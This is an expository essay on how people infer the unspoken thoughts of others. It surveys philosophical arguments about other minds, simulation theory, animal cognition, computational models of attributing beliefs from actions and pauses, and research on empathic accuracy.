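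Crooked Timber's *Induction on a Single Case* (2004) defends the argument by pointing to the past success of such inferences. When I have assumed that other people's bodies are like mine, I have usually been right, so I have some reason to trust the next inference of this kind. The strength of that reason depends on what I am generalising about, since my record is excellent for navels but poor for bow ties. Sober explains the difference by arguing that facts about myself are no evidence about anyone else until I add background assumptions. It is sensible to suppose that other people drink water because they are thirsty, as I do, but silly to suppose that everyone walking down State Street at lunchtime craves spicy food because I do. Silent people's thoughts seem to vary at least as much as their lunch preferences, so my own thoughts are a poor guide to theirs without further assumptions.

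Another defence, described as more convincing in the Encyclopedia.com entry *Other Minds*, is to imagine other people using the argument about me. If they saw me groan and hold my jaw, they would infer that I had toothache, and I know that they would usually be right. So the method would work in the cases I can check. But suppose the woman looks up from her crossword, sees the passenger staring out of the window, and infers from her own experience what he is thinking. He knows what he was thinking, and would expect her to get it wrong nearly every time. So the test that supports using the method to infer toothache also shows that it is unreliable for inferring what a silent person is thinking.

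### Whether anyone could check the conclusion

Critics also objected that nobody can check the argument's conclusion, even in principle. Telepathy would not help, because if I came to have your thought, it would be my thought, and Ayer remarked that telepathy is in this respect "no better than the telephone".

This objection has good replies. Scientists accept many hypotheses they can't check directly. Hyslop and Jackson added that if we could verify the conclusion directly, we could also refute it, so the two possibilities cancel out and the argument is as strong as before. Another critic of the objection pointed out that the mere possibility of getting more evidence can't change the strength of the evidence we have.

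We can check many specific attributions against what people do or say, once we accept that they have minds and mean what they say. The woman may write IRIS, or tell the passenger what she was thinking. Her report may be inaccurate, but it is still useful evidence, and psychologists have used such reports to measure how often people mistake their own thoughts for someone else's.

### Learning what a thought is from one's own case

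Norman Malcolm thought that both objections missed the argument's "most fundamental error", which was the assumption that I learn from my own case what thoughts and feelings are and then extend the idea to other people. *Augustine on Reasoning from One's Own Case* (Matthews, 1998) quotes this criticism from Malcolm's 1958 paper.

Malcolm was following Wittgenstein. Suppose I name one of my sensations, and nothing anyone else can observe bears on whether I later use the name correctly. Then whatever seems right to me will be right, so there is no such thing as getting it right. Wittgenstein also doubted that I could extend the idea of pain from my own case to someone else's by saying that the other person has the same as I have when I am in pain. He compared this to explaining "It's 5 o'clock on the sun" by saying that the sun then has the same time as we do when our clocks show five. We tell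 the time of day by the sun's position in the sky, so this explanation leaves "the same time" on the sun undefined.

P. F. Strawson argued that someone without the idea of other people would have no idea of her own case either, and so could not begin the argument. She might learn to expect pain whenever a hot iron touched a certain body, which we would call hers. By analogy, she would expect pain when the iron touched a similar body. She would try this, find no pain, and conclude that the analogy was mistaken.

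Ayer replied to Wittgenstein that I can check one private sensation against others. Strawson doubted that every identification needs a test of correctness. Malcolm's alternative was to treat behaviour as a criterion of mental states, a connection meant to be closer than that between a disease and its symptoms. Wittgenstein had suggested that when a child hurts himself and cries, adults teach him words to use in place of crying. If so, pain behaviour is part of how we learn what "pain" means. Vaaja sees a difficulty in using this against the sceptic. People can groan without being in pain, and a criterion with exceptions can't put another person's pain beyond doubt.

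This dispute matters less for a specific thought about a crossword. We know what it is to work on 7 down because we learned what crosswords are from newspapers and other people. But criteria don't help the passenger much either because, unlike pain, being stuck on 7 down has no natural expression that words can replace.

### Inference to the best explanation

Many philosophers now prefer another argument, that other minds are the best explanation of how other people behave. Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody can see, because electrons best explain things that people can see. In 1984 Pargetter argued that we can believe in other minds for the same reason. He considered some rival explanations of how other people behave and found them all implausible: God might be working them like puppets, I might be the only person whose behaviour has mental causes, or other people might have mental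 states entirely unlike mine.

This argument seems to avoid the problem of the single case. If we look inside one moving car and find an engine and a box of Kleenex, we have good reason to believe that all the moving cars on the freeway have engines, because an engine explains why a car moves and a box of Kleenex doesn't. The argument can also cover animals and people who behave very differently from me. David Chalmers wrote that it was probably as good a solution as we are going to get.

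However, seeing a car move gives us little evidence of how many cylinders its engine has. Similarly, "she is thinking" explains why the woman's pen has stopped, but "she is thinking about flowers" explains it no better than "she is thinking about schools". When she writes IRIS, the passenger has more to explain, and the best explanation is the quite specific one that she has just thought of the answer to 7 down.

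Andrew Melnyk objected in 1994 that behaviour alone can't support beliefs about how mental states feel, such as the hurtfulness of pain, which he called their intrinsic content. We know that pain hurts only because we have felt it, so he thought the argument from behaviour must still draw on one's own case. He combined it with the argument from analogy, and suspected that a complete answer might need several approaches. His objection is less serious for thoughts about crosswords, since we can say what such a thought is about without knowing how it feels.

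### Running one's own mind on someone else's situation

These arguments concern what would justify our beliefs about other minds, which is a separate question from how people form them. From the 1960s the usual answer to the second question was that people have an unspoken theory, a body of general knowledge about how beliefs and desires lead to actions. In 1986 Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each criticised this view and proposed that we use our own minds as a model. Alvin Goldman soon became another leading defender of this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* describes the typical procedure as making decisions within a "pretend" context. Quine had said something similar in 1960. According to *Simulation Theory*, he called reports of people's beliefs and desires an "essentially dramatic idiom", and counted this as a reason not to take them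 seriously as science.

In Goldman's version, the process has five steps:

1. The observer works out what he can about the other person's situation, beliefs and desires.
2. He pretends to have those beliefs and desires himself.
3. He lets his own reasoning run on them.
4. He keeps the result separate, so that he doesn't believe it or act on it himself.
5. He attributes the result to the other person.

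Suppose the passenger can see that the woman is pointing at the clue "Flower around a pupil". He can solve it himself and predict that she will write IRIS, without a theory of how people solve crosswords. A theory that gave the same prediction would have to include much of what solvers know about flowers, eyes and schools.

He could make this very specific prediction only because he knew which clue she was working on. Simulation takes us from a problem to an answer. With a silent person, he would have to work in the other direction, by supposing that she is working on a certain clue, running the simulation, and comparing the result with what she does. But he would sit there holding a pen whichever clue he was working on, so the comparison doesn't help him identify hers.

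Simulation theorists disagree about the last step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman differs from Gordon and Heal in thinking that an observer who simulates must already be able to attribute mental states to himself. His version therefore resembles the argument from analogy, with an imagined case in place of a remembered one, and Malcolm's doubts apply to it. In Gordon's view, the observer shifts his point of view in imagination until "I" refers to the other person, and then thinks about the world from there, without looking into his own mind and drawing a conclusion about the other's. This may answer Malcolm, but the observer still needs a way to decide which point of view to adopt.

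Heal limits simulation to rational connections between the contents of thoughts, which hold when one thought gives a reason for another. If the woman believes that 7 down has four letters and is a flower, her beliefs support the answer IRIS, as they would for anyone. The passenger can therefore follow her reasoning by thinking about the clue himself, which Heal calls co-cognition. He can't find out this way how three glasses of whisky would affect her. He would need to know what whisky does to people, or drink some himself.

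Heal's restriction is reasonable, but it leaves out much of what may happen during a silence. The answer might remind the woman of a school friend called Iris, and then of some money that Iris never paid back. The connection between the flower and the money is an accident of her past, so nobody could discover it by reasoning well about the clue.

Goldman used simulation to explain a common kind of mistake. In the second step, the observer has to adopt new beliefs and also set aside those the other person doesn't share. Goldman called this setting aside quarantine, and thought that people often do it badly. Suppose the passenger did the same crossword that morning. He tries to imagine not knowing the answer to 7 down, but he can't quite put it out of his mind. The answer affects his simulation, so the clue seems easy and he concludes that she must be about to write IRIS. He may not notice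 the mistake, because a conclusion that comes from his own knowledge may feel the same as one that comes from her situation.

An observer's own beliefs can also affect the result when he does not know what the other person believes, because he may leave his own in place. He has only a few such gaps to fill for a close friend, but nearly everything he puts into a simulation of a silent stranger may be his own.

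These mistakes are not conclusive evidence for simulation. If we use a theory instead, it could include a rough rule that other people know what we know, which would produce many of the same errors.

### Animals and two kinds of error

George Romanes (1848–1894), a younger friend of Darwin's, made the argument from analogy into a method for studying animals. When an animal did something, he assumed that its mental process was the same one that would lead him to do it. He relied heavily on other people's stories of clever animals. If a dog opens a gate by lifting the latch, for example, someone using this method might conclude that the dog understands what the latch is for, because a person who lifted it would.

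C. Lloyd Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head, and Morgan had seen how he learned to do it. Tony used to push his head through the railings in different places to look out, until one day he happened to lift the latch and the gate swung open. He gradually came to do it without hesitation, but a visitor who saw only the finished trick could easily think he had worked it out. In 1894 Morgan laid down the rule now known as Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. He later added that a higher explanation is acceptable if we have independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

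The canon reduces the risk of anthropomorphism, which here means wrongly crediting an animal with a human trait. But as Sober points out, we can also wrongly deny that an animal has such a trait, and the canon makes that error more likely. A rule of always assuming that animals are like us would have the reverse effect. In Sober's view, protecting us against one of the errors is not enough to justify either rule. He also notes that Morgan thought the simplest view was that animals are just like us, and meant the canon to counteract it, so the common belief that Morgan regarded his canon as a principle of simplicity is mistaken.

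Sober examined this idea of simplicity using biologists' practice of preferring the family tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. Suppose that humans and another species both show some behaviour, that their distant ancestors did not, and that either of two mental mechanisms could produce it. We know that humans have the first. If the other species has it too, it may have evolved just once, in a common ancestor. If the other species has the second, at least two changes must have occurred. Frans de Waal has used this argument to defend moderate anthropomorphism, especially about our closest relatives.

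Sober shows that the argument has limits:

- *The behaviour must come from a common ancestor.* If the family tree suggests that it evolved separately in the two species, both hypotheses require two changes. So human slavery is no guide to the psychology of ants that biologists call slave-makers.
- *Differences between brains can remove the advantage.* If different physical states produce the behaviour in the two species, this may be one mental state with two physical forms or two different mental states. Counting changes doesn't favour either.
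- *There must be some behaviour to explain.* Suppose we ask whether chimpanzees have beliefs about beliefs, and they have not yet done anything that would require them. Then it takes no more changes to say that they don't have such beliefs than to say that they do.

Even where Sober's argument works, it applies only to kinds of mental state. It might support the view that sympathy leads an ape to put its arm around a companion who has just lost a fight. But we can't use it to infer what the ape is thinking about the companion, because a species doesn't inherit particular thoughts.

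In a 2014 paper, Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss argued that researchers are sometimes biased towards "anthropectomy", their word for the mistake of denying animals human traits that they really have. They argued that the bias can affect both how researchers choose the null hypothesis and which error they would rather risk, but that nothing in the statistical method forces it on them. In a standard test, a psychologist starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, and rejects it only if the data would be very unlikely were it true. If the null hypothesis is that apes don't understand what others see, an experiment with six apes may easily fail to reject it even if it is false. Readers may then take the result as evidence that apes lack the ability.

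In a 2013 paper on Morgan's canon, Buckner criticised researchers for often comparing animals with an inflated picture of human thought, a mistake he called "anthropofabulation". People use cues such as the direction of a rival's eyes to judge what others can see, and we don't conclude that they understand nothing about seeing. Yet a sceptic may say that a chimpanzee doesn't really understand seeing because it relies on such cues. Buckner recommended following David Hume, who held that when people and animals do the same thing, we should test any explanation of it on both.

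Buckner's warning also applies to the first premise of the argument from analogy when both parties are human. The passenger may remember pausing over crosswords to try one meaning of a clue after another, when he really stared at the page with nothing definite in mind until a word came to him. If so, when he supposes that the woman must be going through the possible meanings of "flower", he attributes to her something he doesn't do himself.

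## How observers read thoughts into pauses and sparse movements

People attribute motives so readily that they do it even to moving cardboard shapes. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes by photographing cardboard shapes and moving them slightly between exposures. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around near a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened.

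One woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though by the end she was calling the large triangle "he". All the others described living beings, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 women, to treat the shapes as people and asked them about particular scenes. Everyone said the triangles fought. Thirty-three said the disc went into the rectangle because it was frightened or wanted shelter, and 27 said the large triangle then chased or attacked it. They agreed much less about the cause of the fight. Eighteen thought two men were fighting over a woman, and eleven thought the large triangle was a bully. Two thought the other shapes had teased the large triangle, and one took the large triangle for an angry mother whose children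 had come home late.

So the viewers mostly agreed about what the shapes were doing, but often disagreed about why. The movements account for some of the agreement. When 44 other women watched the film backwards, nearly all still saw human actions, but their stories varied far more. In one, the large triangle is a prisoner who escapes his executioner. In another, two parents quarrel over a child.

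A triangle has no motives, so the most a viewer of Heider and Simmel's film could get right is what the film-makers had in mind. Heider and Simmel were not trying to find out whether viewers interpreted the film correctly. Viewers may also disagree about whether there is anything social to interpret. Dartmouth's *Socialness Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2022) reports a study in which people differed over which information was social.

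### Assuming that people act sensibly

A person who walks somewhere has motives, and an observer can often work them out by assuming that people choose efficient ways to get what they want, given what they believe. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built this assumption into a computer model and compared its predictions with people's judgements.

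In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but it has only two parking spots for them. He can see the Korean truck in the nearer spot. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the other spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

Observers judge that he likes Mexican food best, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. He would have stopped at the first truck if he liked Korean food best, and stayed at the second if he liked Lebanese food best. He must have thought the Mexican truck was likely enough to be there that the walk was worthwhile. Since he then turned away from the Lebanese truck, he probably likes that food least.

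In the model, the student notices whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs, and usually takes the step he expects to lead to the best meal for the least walking. The model then uses Bayes' rule to infer from his route which combinations of beliefs and desires are probable.

Sixteen people rated what the student wanted and believed in 73 such scenarios. The correlation between the model's predictions and the average ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 is a perfect fit. When Baker and colleagues removed the model's penalty for walking, the correlations fell to 0.75 and 0.10. A simple rule based on which way the student was moving predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but it predicted the desire ratings less well.

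Efficiency is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought observers need. Without it, the same walk would also fit a student who loves Lebanese food and always does the opposite of what he wants. The assumption also works well here because the researchers limited what the student could be thinking about. Everyone knew that he wanted lunch and which trucks there were. On a real campus, he might have gone round the building to look for a friend. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios in which the student's route made no sense for a rational agent, and an observer would have needed some other assumption to interpret those.

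### What a pause can convey

People seem to interpret a pause, which has no route to observe, much as they interpret a walk, by assuming that someone spends time or effort for a reason. Suppose a friend immediately chooses a movie over hiking, then hesitates for a long time before choosing a movie over a museum. She probably prefers museums to hiking, because she took longer to reject the museum. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to show that response times can reveal a preference that the choices don't.

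One model treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence that ends when the evidence for one option reaches a threshold. The more a person prefers one option, the sooner this happens. In the accompanying experiments, observers inferred stronger preferences from faster choices, but drew weaker conclusions when they knew the person had chosen carelessly.

When a friend hesitates after you ask her a question, you know what she is thinking about because you asked the question. In *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation*, Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023) also told observers the problem, but asked them to judge what kind of thinking had happened during the pause.

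### Alex and the Rush Hour puzzles

They used Rush Hour, a puzzle in which cars of different lengths stand on a six-by-six grid. Each car can slide only along its own row or column and can't pass through another car. The aim is to get a red car to the exit on the right.

The researchers first wrote a program, the solver, to estimate how much thinking a puzzle needs. It starts with the goal of moving the red car out. If other cars are in the way, moving each of them becomes a sub-goal, and if something blocks one of those cars, moving that becomes a further sub-goal. The solver saves effort by usually starting with the blockage that looks easiest to clear, which it estimates with two rules:

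cost of clearing a blockage = cost of the cheapest move that clears it

cost of a move = 1 + cost of clearing whatever is in its way + 1 if it would block a later move

For example, a car counts as 1 if it can slide straight out of the way, and as 2 if another car has to move first and nothing blocks that other car.

The solver can still waste effort. It chooses partly at random, looks little more than one move ahead on average, and starts again if it gets into a loop or its plan gets too long. So for each puzzle it produces a range for how many moves someone might have to consider. To convert moves into seconds, Berke and colleagues had five people each solve four puzzles in their heads, and estimated that thinking about one move takes 1.8 seconds on average (standard deviation 0.65 seconds).

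The model then infers what filled a pause from its length. In the first experiment, a character called Alex solves the puzzles and sometimes daydreams. Before the pause, the model assigns a daydream a probability of one half and treats any length up to a minute as equally likely.

Berke, Sterling and colleagues (2024), in *No signatures of first-person biases in Theory of Mind judgments about thinking*, illustrate the game with a puzzle that takes five moves. The green, purple, light blue and pink cars slide aside in turn, and then the red car can leave. If we assume for simplicity that Alex considers only these five moves, thinking should take about 9 seconds (5 × 1.8), with a standard deviation of 3.25 (5 × 0.65).

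A 10-second pause is more likely if Alex was only thinking (a probability density of about 0.117 per second) than if Alex was also daydreaming (about 0.010), because the daydream could have lasted any length of time up to a minute. The two explanations started out equally likely, so the chance that Alex daydreamed is now 0.010 ÷ (0.010 + 0.117), or about 8 per cent.

If Alex pauses for 30 seconds instead, thinking alone could explain the pause only if it took more than six standard deviations longer than expected. So Alex almost certainly daydreamed, probably for about 21 seconds. But the same pause supports a quite different conclusion if the puzzle is harder and Alex has to consider 15 moves.

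| Moves considered | Expected thinking time | Pause | Chance of a daydream | Expected share of the pause spent daydreaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 seconds | 10 seconds | 8% | 2% |
| 5 | 9 seconds | 30 seconds | Nearly 100% | 70% |
| 15 | 27 seconds | 30 seconds | 21% | 6% |

The full model also allows for false starts and for people's imprecise sense of time, so its conclusions are less clear-cut.

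Berke and colleagues tested the model on 120 people, using videos of 12 puzzles. People could study each puzzle for ten seconds before its video began. The video showed the motionless puzzle for the length of the pause, then the words "Got it!" and the solution. Afterwards, people moved a slider between "thinking for the whole pause" and "daydreaming for the whole pause". Each puzzle had three pause lengths: 15 seconds, 30 seconds and another between 2.5 seconds and a minute.

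In the second experiment, another 120 people learned that Alex had solved all the puzzles before and might remember all, some or none of each solution. They judged how much Alex had remembered after pauses of 1 to 10 seconds. A 3-second pause on the five-move puzzle leaves time to think about only one or two moves, so Alex probably remembered the rest.

The researchers compared three models with the average judgement for each video:

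| What the model uses | Correlation, thinking or daydreaming | Correlation, solving or remembering |
|---|---|---|
| A solver that saves effort | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| A solver that doesn't save effort | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Only the number of moves in the solution | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The second solver works through the possible positions in order without favouring the promising ones. It still fits quite well, which suggests that people estimate how much thinking a puzzle needs. The first solver's better fit suggests that they also expect others to think efficiently, which Berke and colleagues call the principle of rational mental effort. The third model is a weak comparison because it ignores the length of the pause. A simple rule combining the number of moves with the length of the pause would have been a stronger one.

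### Nobody was solving the puzzles

Alex was fictional, and the researchers chose the lengths of the pauses, some of them at random, so there was no actual daydreaming or remembering for the observers to detect. The correlations are good evidence of how people judge a pause, but they can't show that people judge it correctly.

The observers also had help that people don't get when they watch a stranger. Before the first experiment, they watched two videos of Alex solving puzzles without daydreaming, with pauses set to the average times the model predicted. They therefore began judging with expectations close to the model's predictions.

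The observers also had only two processes to choose between. A 30-second pause on the five-move puzzle could also have come from someone who found the answer in about 9 seconds and then went through it twice more to check, or from someone who spent 20 seconds wondering whether the oven was on. The second case counts as daydreaming here, but observers couldn't use the slider to record what the person was thinking about.

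Berke and colleagues suggested that their approach could also explain how people infer which goal someone is thinking about, if some goals need more thought than others. In an earlier study, *Thinking about thinking through inverse reasoning* (2021), Berke and Jara-Ettinger asked people to explain an agent's pauses on the way through a maze. The newest work, *People Reconstruct Others’ Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems*, extends this "inverse reasoning" to judgements of what others are thinking about and how fast they reason. People seem to estimate a problem's difficulty partly by trying it themselves. In Berke and colleagues' 2024 experiment, 294 of 300 observers said they had done so, though their own speed had no detectable effect on their judgements.

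### Same difficulty, different problem

Even if an observer judges the length of a pause perfectly, it can reveal which problem someone is working on only if the possible problems take different amounts of time. In *Thinking takes time*, Richardson and Keil (2022) tested this with children and adults, using a game in which Mario has to collect every treasure on a map by the shortest road, without picking up two of the same colour or shape in a row.

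In one experiment, a player drew a card with either an easy map or a hard one and rang a bell when they found the road. Observers could see both maps but couldn't see which one was on the card. When the bell rang after 3 seconds, adults and children aged six to eight tended to choose the easy map. When it rang after 20 seconds, adults nearly always chose the hard one, while the children's average answers stayed close to the middle of the scale.

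Richardson and Keil then asked people to choose between two hard maps, or between two easy ones, when a player rang the bell after 3 seconds. People of all ages were now equally likely to choose either map, so the time didn't help them choose between maps of the same difficulty. They were still more confident in a quick answer to an easy map than to a hard one. Time would likewise not help the passenger on the train choose among those of the woman's fourteen clues that are about equally hard.

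Richardson and Keil's other experiments were closer to the Rush Hour studies. Children aged five to ten and adults watched players respond to a hard map after 3 or 20 seconds, and judged whether each player was remembering the answer from the day before or working it out for the first time. Adults, older children and younger children as a group all tended to associate quick answers with memory and slow ones with working it out, but the answers of the five- and six-year-olds alone did not differ reliably from guessing. In another experiment, where the players had never seen the maps before, all three age groups thought the quick answers were probably wrong.

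These are sensible judgements about most people, but they can go wrong with an unusual thinker. Richardson and Keil retell a story in which a colleague gives the mathematician John von Neumann a puzzle. Two cyclists start twenty miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly goes back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. The puzzle is to work out how far the fly travels. One can add up an infinite series of ever shorter trips, but it is easier to notice that the cyclists will meet in an hour, so the fly travels 15 miles. Because von Neumann answered at once, his disappointed colleague concluded that he had already heard the trick, but he had in fact summed the series.

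The colleague had every advantage that the Rush Hour observers had. He knew the problem, knew when von Neumann began thinking about it, and heard the right answer. But he wrongly assumed that von Neumann would take as long as other people to sum the series.

### Maxi's chocolate

A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is outside, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. He comes back wanting his chocolate. Where will he look? Psychologists have used this story and others like it since 1983 to test whether children understand that someone can have a false belief. Most people over four or five say he will look in the blue cupboard.

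Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, ask why nearly everyone agrees that Maxi will look for his food where he left it, since the story does not strictly imply this. Maxi may know that his mother likes to keep food in the green cupboard, he may have agreed with her that she would move it, or he may have strange ideas about how objects behave. Readers don't consider these possibilities because a storyteller would normally mention them, but in ordinary life nobody has removed such complications in advance.

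Apperly and colleagues think this leaves observers with two problems, one of which they call the problem of infinite observations. To establish exactly what Maxi believes, an observer would have to see everything he might do because of that belief. He might believe the chocolate is in the blue cupboard every day except Thursdays, and watching him on a Monday won't rule this out. An observer therefore has to fill in the missing observations with background assumptions. Two groups may use different assumptions without either making a mistake in logic.

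The other problem is irrationality. Suppose Maxi chooses chocolate over crisps, crisps over an apple, and the apple over chocolate. If he has consistent preferences, at least one of these choices was a mistake, but we can't work out which one by assuming he is rational. The observer has to decide where to stop treating him as rational, and different decisions lead to different accounts of what he really wants.

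Someone who favours Bayesian models can reply that an observer doesn't need to rule out the belief about Thursdays, only to give it a very low prior. This is right, but it doesn't explain how people come to have similar priors. Apperly and colleagues also point out that such models have succeeded only in small invented worlds, with a short list of possible beliefs and desires. The food trucks and the Rush Hour puzzles both fit that description.

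Their own account adapts research on how people think of possibilities, such as what to have for dinner after a painful visit to the dentist. They divide mindreading into three steps:

1. *Partition.* The observer uses rules to exclude most of the thoughts that anyone could have. Anna Karenina can't have had opinions about smartphones.
2. *Consideration set.* A few plausible candidates come to mind. Which ones they are depends on the observer's history of talking and doing things with other people, which leads members of a group to think of similar things.
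3. *Selection.* The observer chooses the most appropriate candidate, given what else they know about the person and what others would accept as reasonable.

Apperly and colleagues call this coordination because the observer is trying to reach the answer a group would agree on if it had time to discuss the matter. They call it asynchronous because the observer can do it alone, relying on past conversations. Simulation requires the observer to be similar to the other person in relevant ways, but on their account the two only need to have learned to interpret people by the same standards.

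The steps are easy to apply to Maxi. He was outside, so the observer can rule out that he saw the chocolate move. The blue and green cupboards both come to mind because the story mentions them. The observer then chooses the blue one, because anyone who said "green" would have to invent a reason.

This explains well why people agree about Maxi, but he is an easy case because he is fictional. His beliefs depend on the story and on how readers normally interpret such stories, so agreement among competent readers nearly settles what he believes. A real boy has beliefs of his own, so observers could agree about them and still be wrong.

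### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Suppose a real boy puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard, knowing that his mother always moves it to the green one. Observers who don't know about her habit will all agree that he expects to find it in the blue cupboard, but when he comes back, he will go straight to the green one.

Apperly and colleagues argue that successful mindreading can't just mean being accurate, because observers never have enough evidence to determine a single right answer. But a lack of conclusive evidence doesn't change what counts as being right. Jurors rarely have conclusive evidence either, but if they agree to convict an innocent person, they have still made a mistake, however reasonable their discussion was.

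One of the paper's examples shows the difference between an appropriate choice and a correct belief. Bruno, a secretary, has to choose a birthday present from the staff for Tulip, the head of department. He is confident that she would like a wine-tasting class best, but drawing attention to her liking for alcohol might be awkward, so he settles on opera tickets. The tickets may well be the better gift, because other people's reactions are part of what makes a gift appropriate. But Bruno's belief about what Tulip would like best is correct only if she would prefer the class.

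Apperly and colleagues anticipate some of this objection. They say their claim is about how people perform, not about what makes an attribution true, and that social agreement is only the practical standard of good mindreading. They also count the person whose thoughts are in question as a member of the group. If the boy joined the discussion, he could tell the others about his mother's habit, and they would change their minds. But their answer would improve because he gave them evidence they lacked, and a single observer who asked him would improve their answer just as much.

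Different groups can also settle on different answers. In a study that Apperly and colleagues describe, adults aged 18 to 25 looked at a picture of a man with his daughter and chose among four interpretations. With no further information, 60 per cent thought he was concentrating on what she was saying. Another group read that he had invited her out to tell her he was divorcing her mother, and 80 per cent thought he was worried about giving her the news. Adults aged 53 to 60 were more likely than younger adults to think he was annoyed with her. The picture had no correct answer, but if it had shown a real man whose daughter had annoyed him, the younger adults would have agreed on the wrong interpretation.

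Much of the support for the account comes from lasting differences between people. Nearly all children acquire the basic concepts of belief and desire, yet some remain better than others at tests of mindreading. A review of 76 studies that followed children over time found a correlation of 0.40 between earlier and later scores. Apperly and colleagues attribute these lasting differences to how much practice people have had at interpreting others in ways their group accepts. That is plausible, but the same practice could also make children more accurate by teaching them what people are usually thinking. Test scores are unlikely to distinguish between these explanations, because researchers often set the right answers by their own judgement or by majority opinion.

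A newer test gives more authority to the people whose thoughts are in question. Young adults from varied backgrounds helped to write stories about social situations that mattered to them, and each author decided the correct interpretation. The 2,612 adolescents and adults who took the test did better on stories by authors who resembled them in background and in traits such as those associated with autism. The best performers were the least affected by resemblance. Apperly and colleagues take this to show that good mindreaders can adjust their assumptions for different people. It also suggests that less flexible observers go wrong when they apply their own group's assumptions to an outsider. An author may not have perfect insight into her own story, but she is much better placed to correct such errors than a majority of readers who make the same mistake.

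Apperly and colleagues recognise that a group may reach an agreement that is "invalid for the target". The risk is greatest when the thinker can't take part in the discussion, as with an infant or a dog. Observers may agree even though they have no past conversations with the thinker to shape which candidate thoughts come to mind, and nobody in the group can say that the right one is missing. Half of Heider and Simmel's second group saw two men fighting over a woman, and they would have seen the same thing if the shapes had been living creatures fighting over food.

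## How accurate the filling-in is

Heider and Simmel's triangles had no thoughts, so a viewer's story about them can't be checked for accuracy. To measure accuracy, a researcher needs a record of the thought that doesn't come from the observer. The thinker can report what she was thinking, or the experimenter can control the content in advance, for instance by choosing which picture she sees. Most silences have neither kind of record, so what psychologists know about accuracy comes from people who could report their thoughts afterwards or from situations that somebody had arranged.

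### Guessing a partner's thoughts

The social psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues published the best-known procedure in 1990. It measures empathic accuracy, which Ickes defined, in words that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* quotes, as the "ability to accurately infer the specific content of another person's thoughts and feelings". He was interested in what people were thinking at a particular moment, not in their lasting traits. In the version with two partners, the procedure has four steps:

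1. Two people talk while a camera records them.
2. Each watches the recording alone, stops it wherever she remembers having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down.
3. Each watches it again. This time it stops at the partner's moments, and she writes down what she thinks the partner had in mind.
4. Independent raters compare each guess with the partner's own entry. They typically give 0 points if the content is different, 1 if it is similar and 2 if it is essentially the same.

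The score is the number of points as a percentage of the maximum. A woman who makes twenty guesses can get up to 40 points. If she gets 8, her score is 20%, whether she got four thoughts exactly right or eight half right.

Ickes gave typical scores in an interview, Meet Innovators' *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?* (2011). Someone who has only a general sense of the conversation's theme and some stereotypes about the partner scores about 5 out of 100. Two strangers who have just met average about 20, and two close friends about 30. Married couples do about as well as best friends. Ickes had never seen anyone reach 100.

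In one comparison, male friends inferred each other's thoughts more accurately than male strangers did, mainly because they knew about each other's lives. This knowledge helped most when the partner was thinking about something in another place or time, which a stranger could not have worked out from the conversation. Friends also talk more than strangers do and tend to have more similar personalities, but neither difference explained the advantage.

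Scores also depend heavily on what the partner says aloud. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, review two experiments in which observers got only part of a recording. In a 1999 experiment, people who heard the sound without the picture did about as well as people who had both. People who saw the picture with a soundtrack too muffled to understand did worse. In the other experiment, from 2007, Hall and Schmid Mast found that even a typed transcript was more useful than silent video. (On a different test, in which people interpret short social scenes, Archer and Akert had concluded that the words didn't help, so the result may depend on what people have to guess.)

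In Hodges and Kezer's experiment, 326 White American students guessed the thoughts of Middle Eastern men in filmed interviews. Students were more accurate when their guesses stayed close to what the man was saying at the time. They were also more accurate when their guesses were more stereotypical, although Hodges and Kezer had predicted the reverse. An earlier study found the same with new mothers. People expect new mothers to be short of sleep and in love with their babies, and they often are. The stereotype acts as a prior in these guesses, so it improves accuracy only to the extent that it is true.

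So a score of 20 is probably too optimistic for a stranger who says nothing. In the train example, the observer has no words to go on, and seeing someone do a crossword gives little indication of their opinion of irises.

### How good the yardstick is

In Ickes's procedure, the thinker's own entry counts as the right answer, but people can be wrong about their own thoughts. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has studied this since the 1970s. His volunteers carry a beeper that goes off at random moments. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and within a day he interviews them in detail about each note.

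In a 2008 study, Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt analysed ten such moments from each of thirty students. About 26 per cent of the moments included inner speech, about 34 per cent included a mental image, and about 22 per cent included what Hurlburt calls unsymbolised thinking, a definite thought without words or images. The students differed greatly, and some had no inner speech in any of their ten moments.

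Hurlburt reports that many volunteers first tell him they always think in words, and are surprised when their own samples contain few or no words. He also finds that people describe their experience poorly on the first day and improve with practice, so he treats the first day mainly as training.

Ickes's participants get no such training, and they write their entries while watching themselves on a screen. Errors in these entries could make the scores too low or too high. If a fifth of the entries are wrong, a perfect mindreader would score about 80 instead of 100, and strangers would still score far below that. But a woman who sees herself frown on the recording may wrongly conclude that she was annoyed. If her partner draws the same conclusion from the frown, the raters give him two points for a thought she never had.

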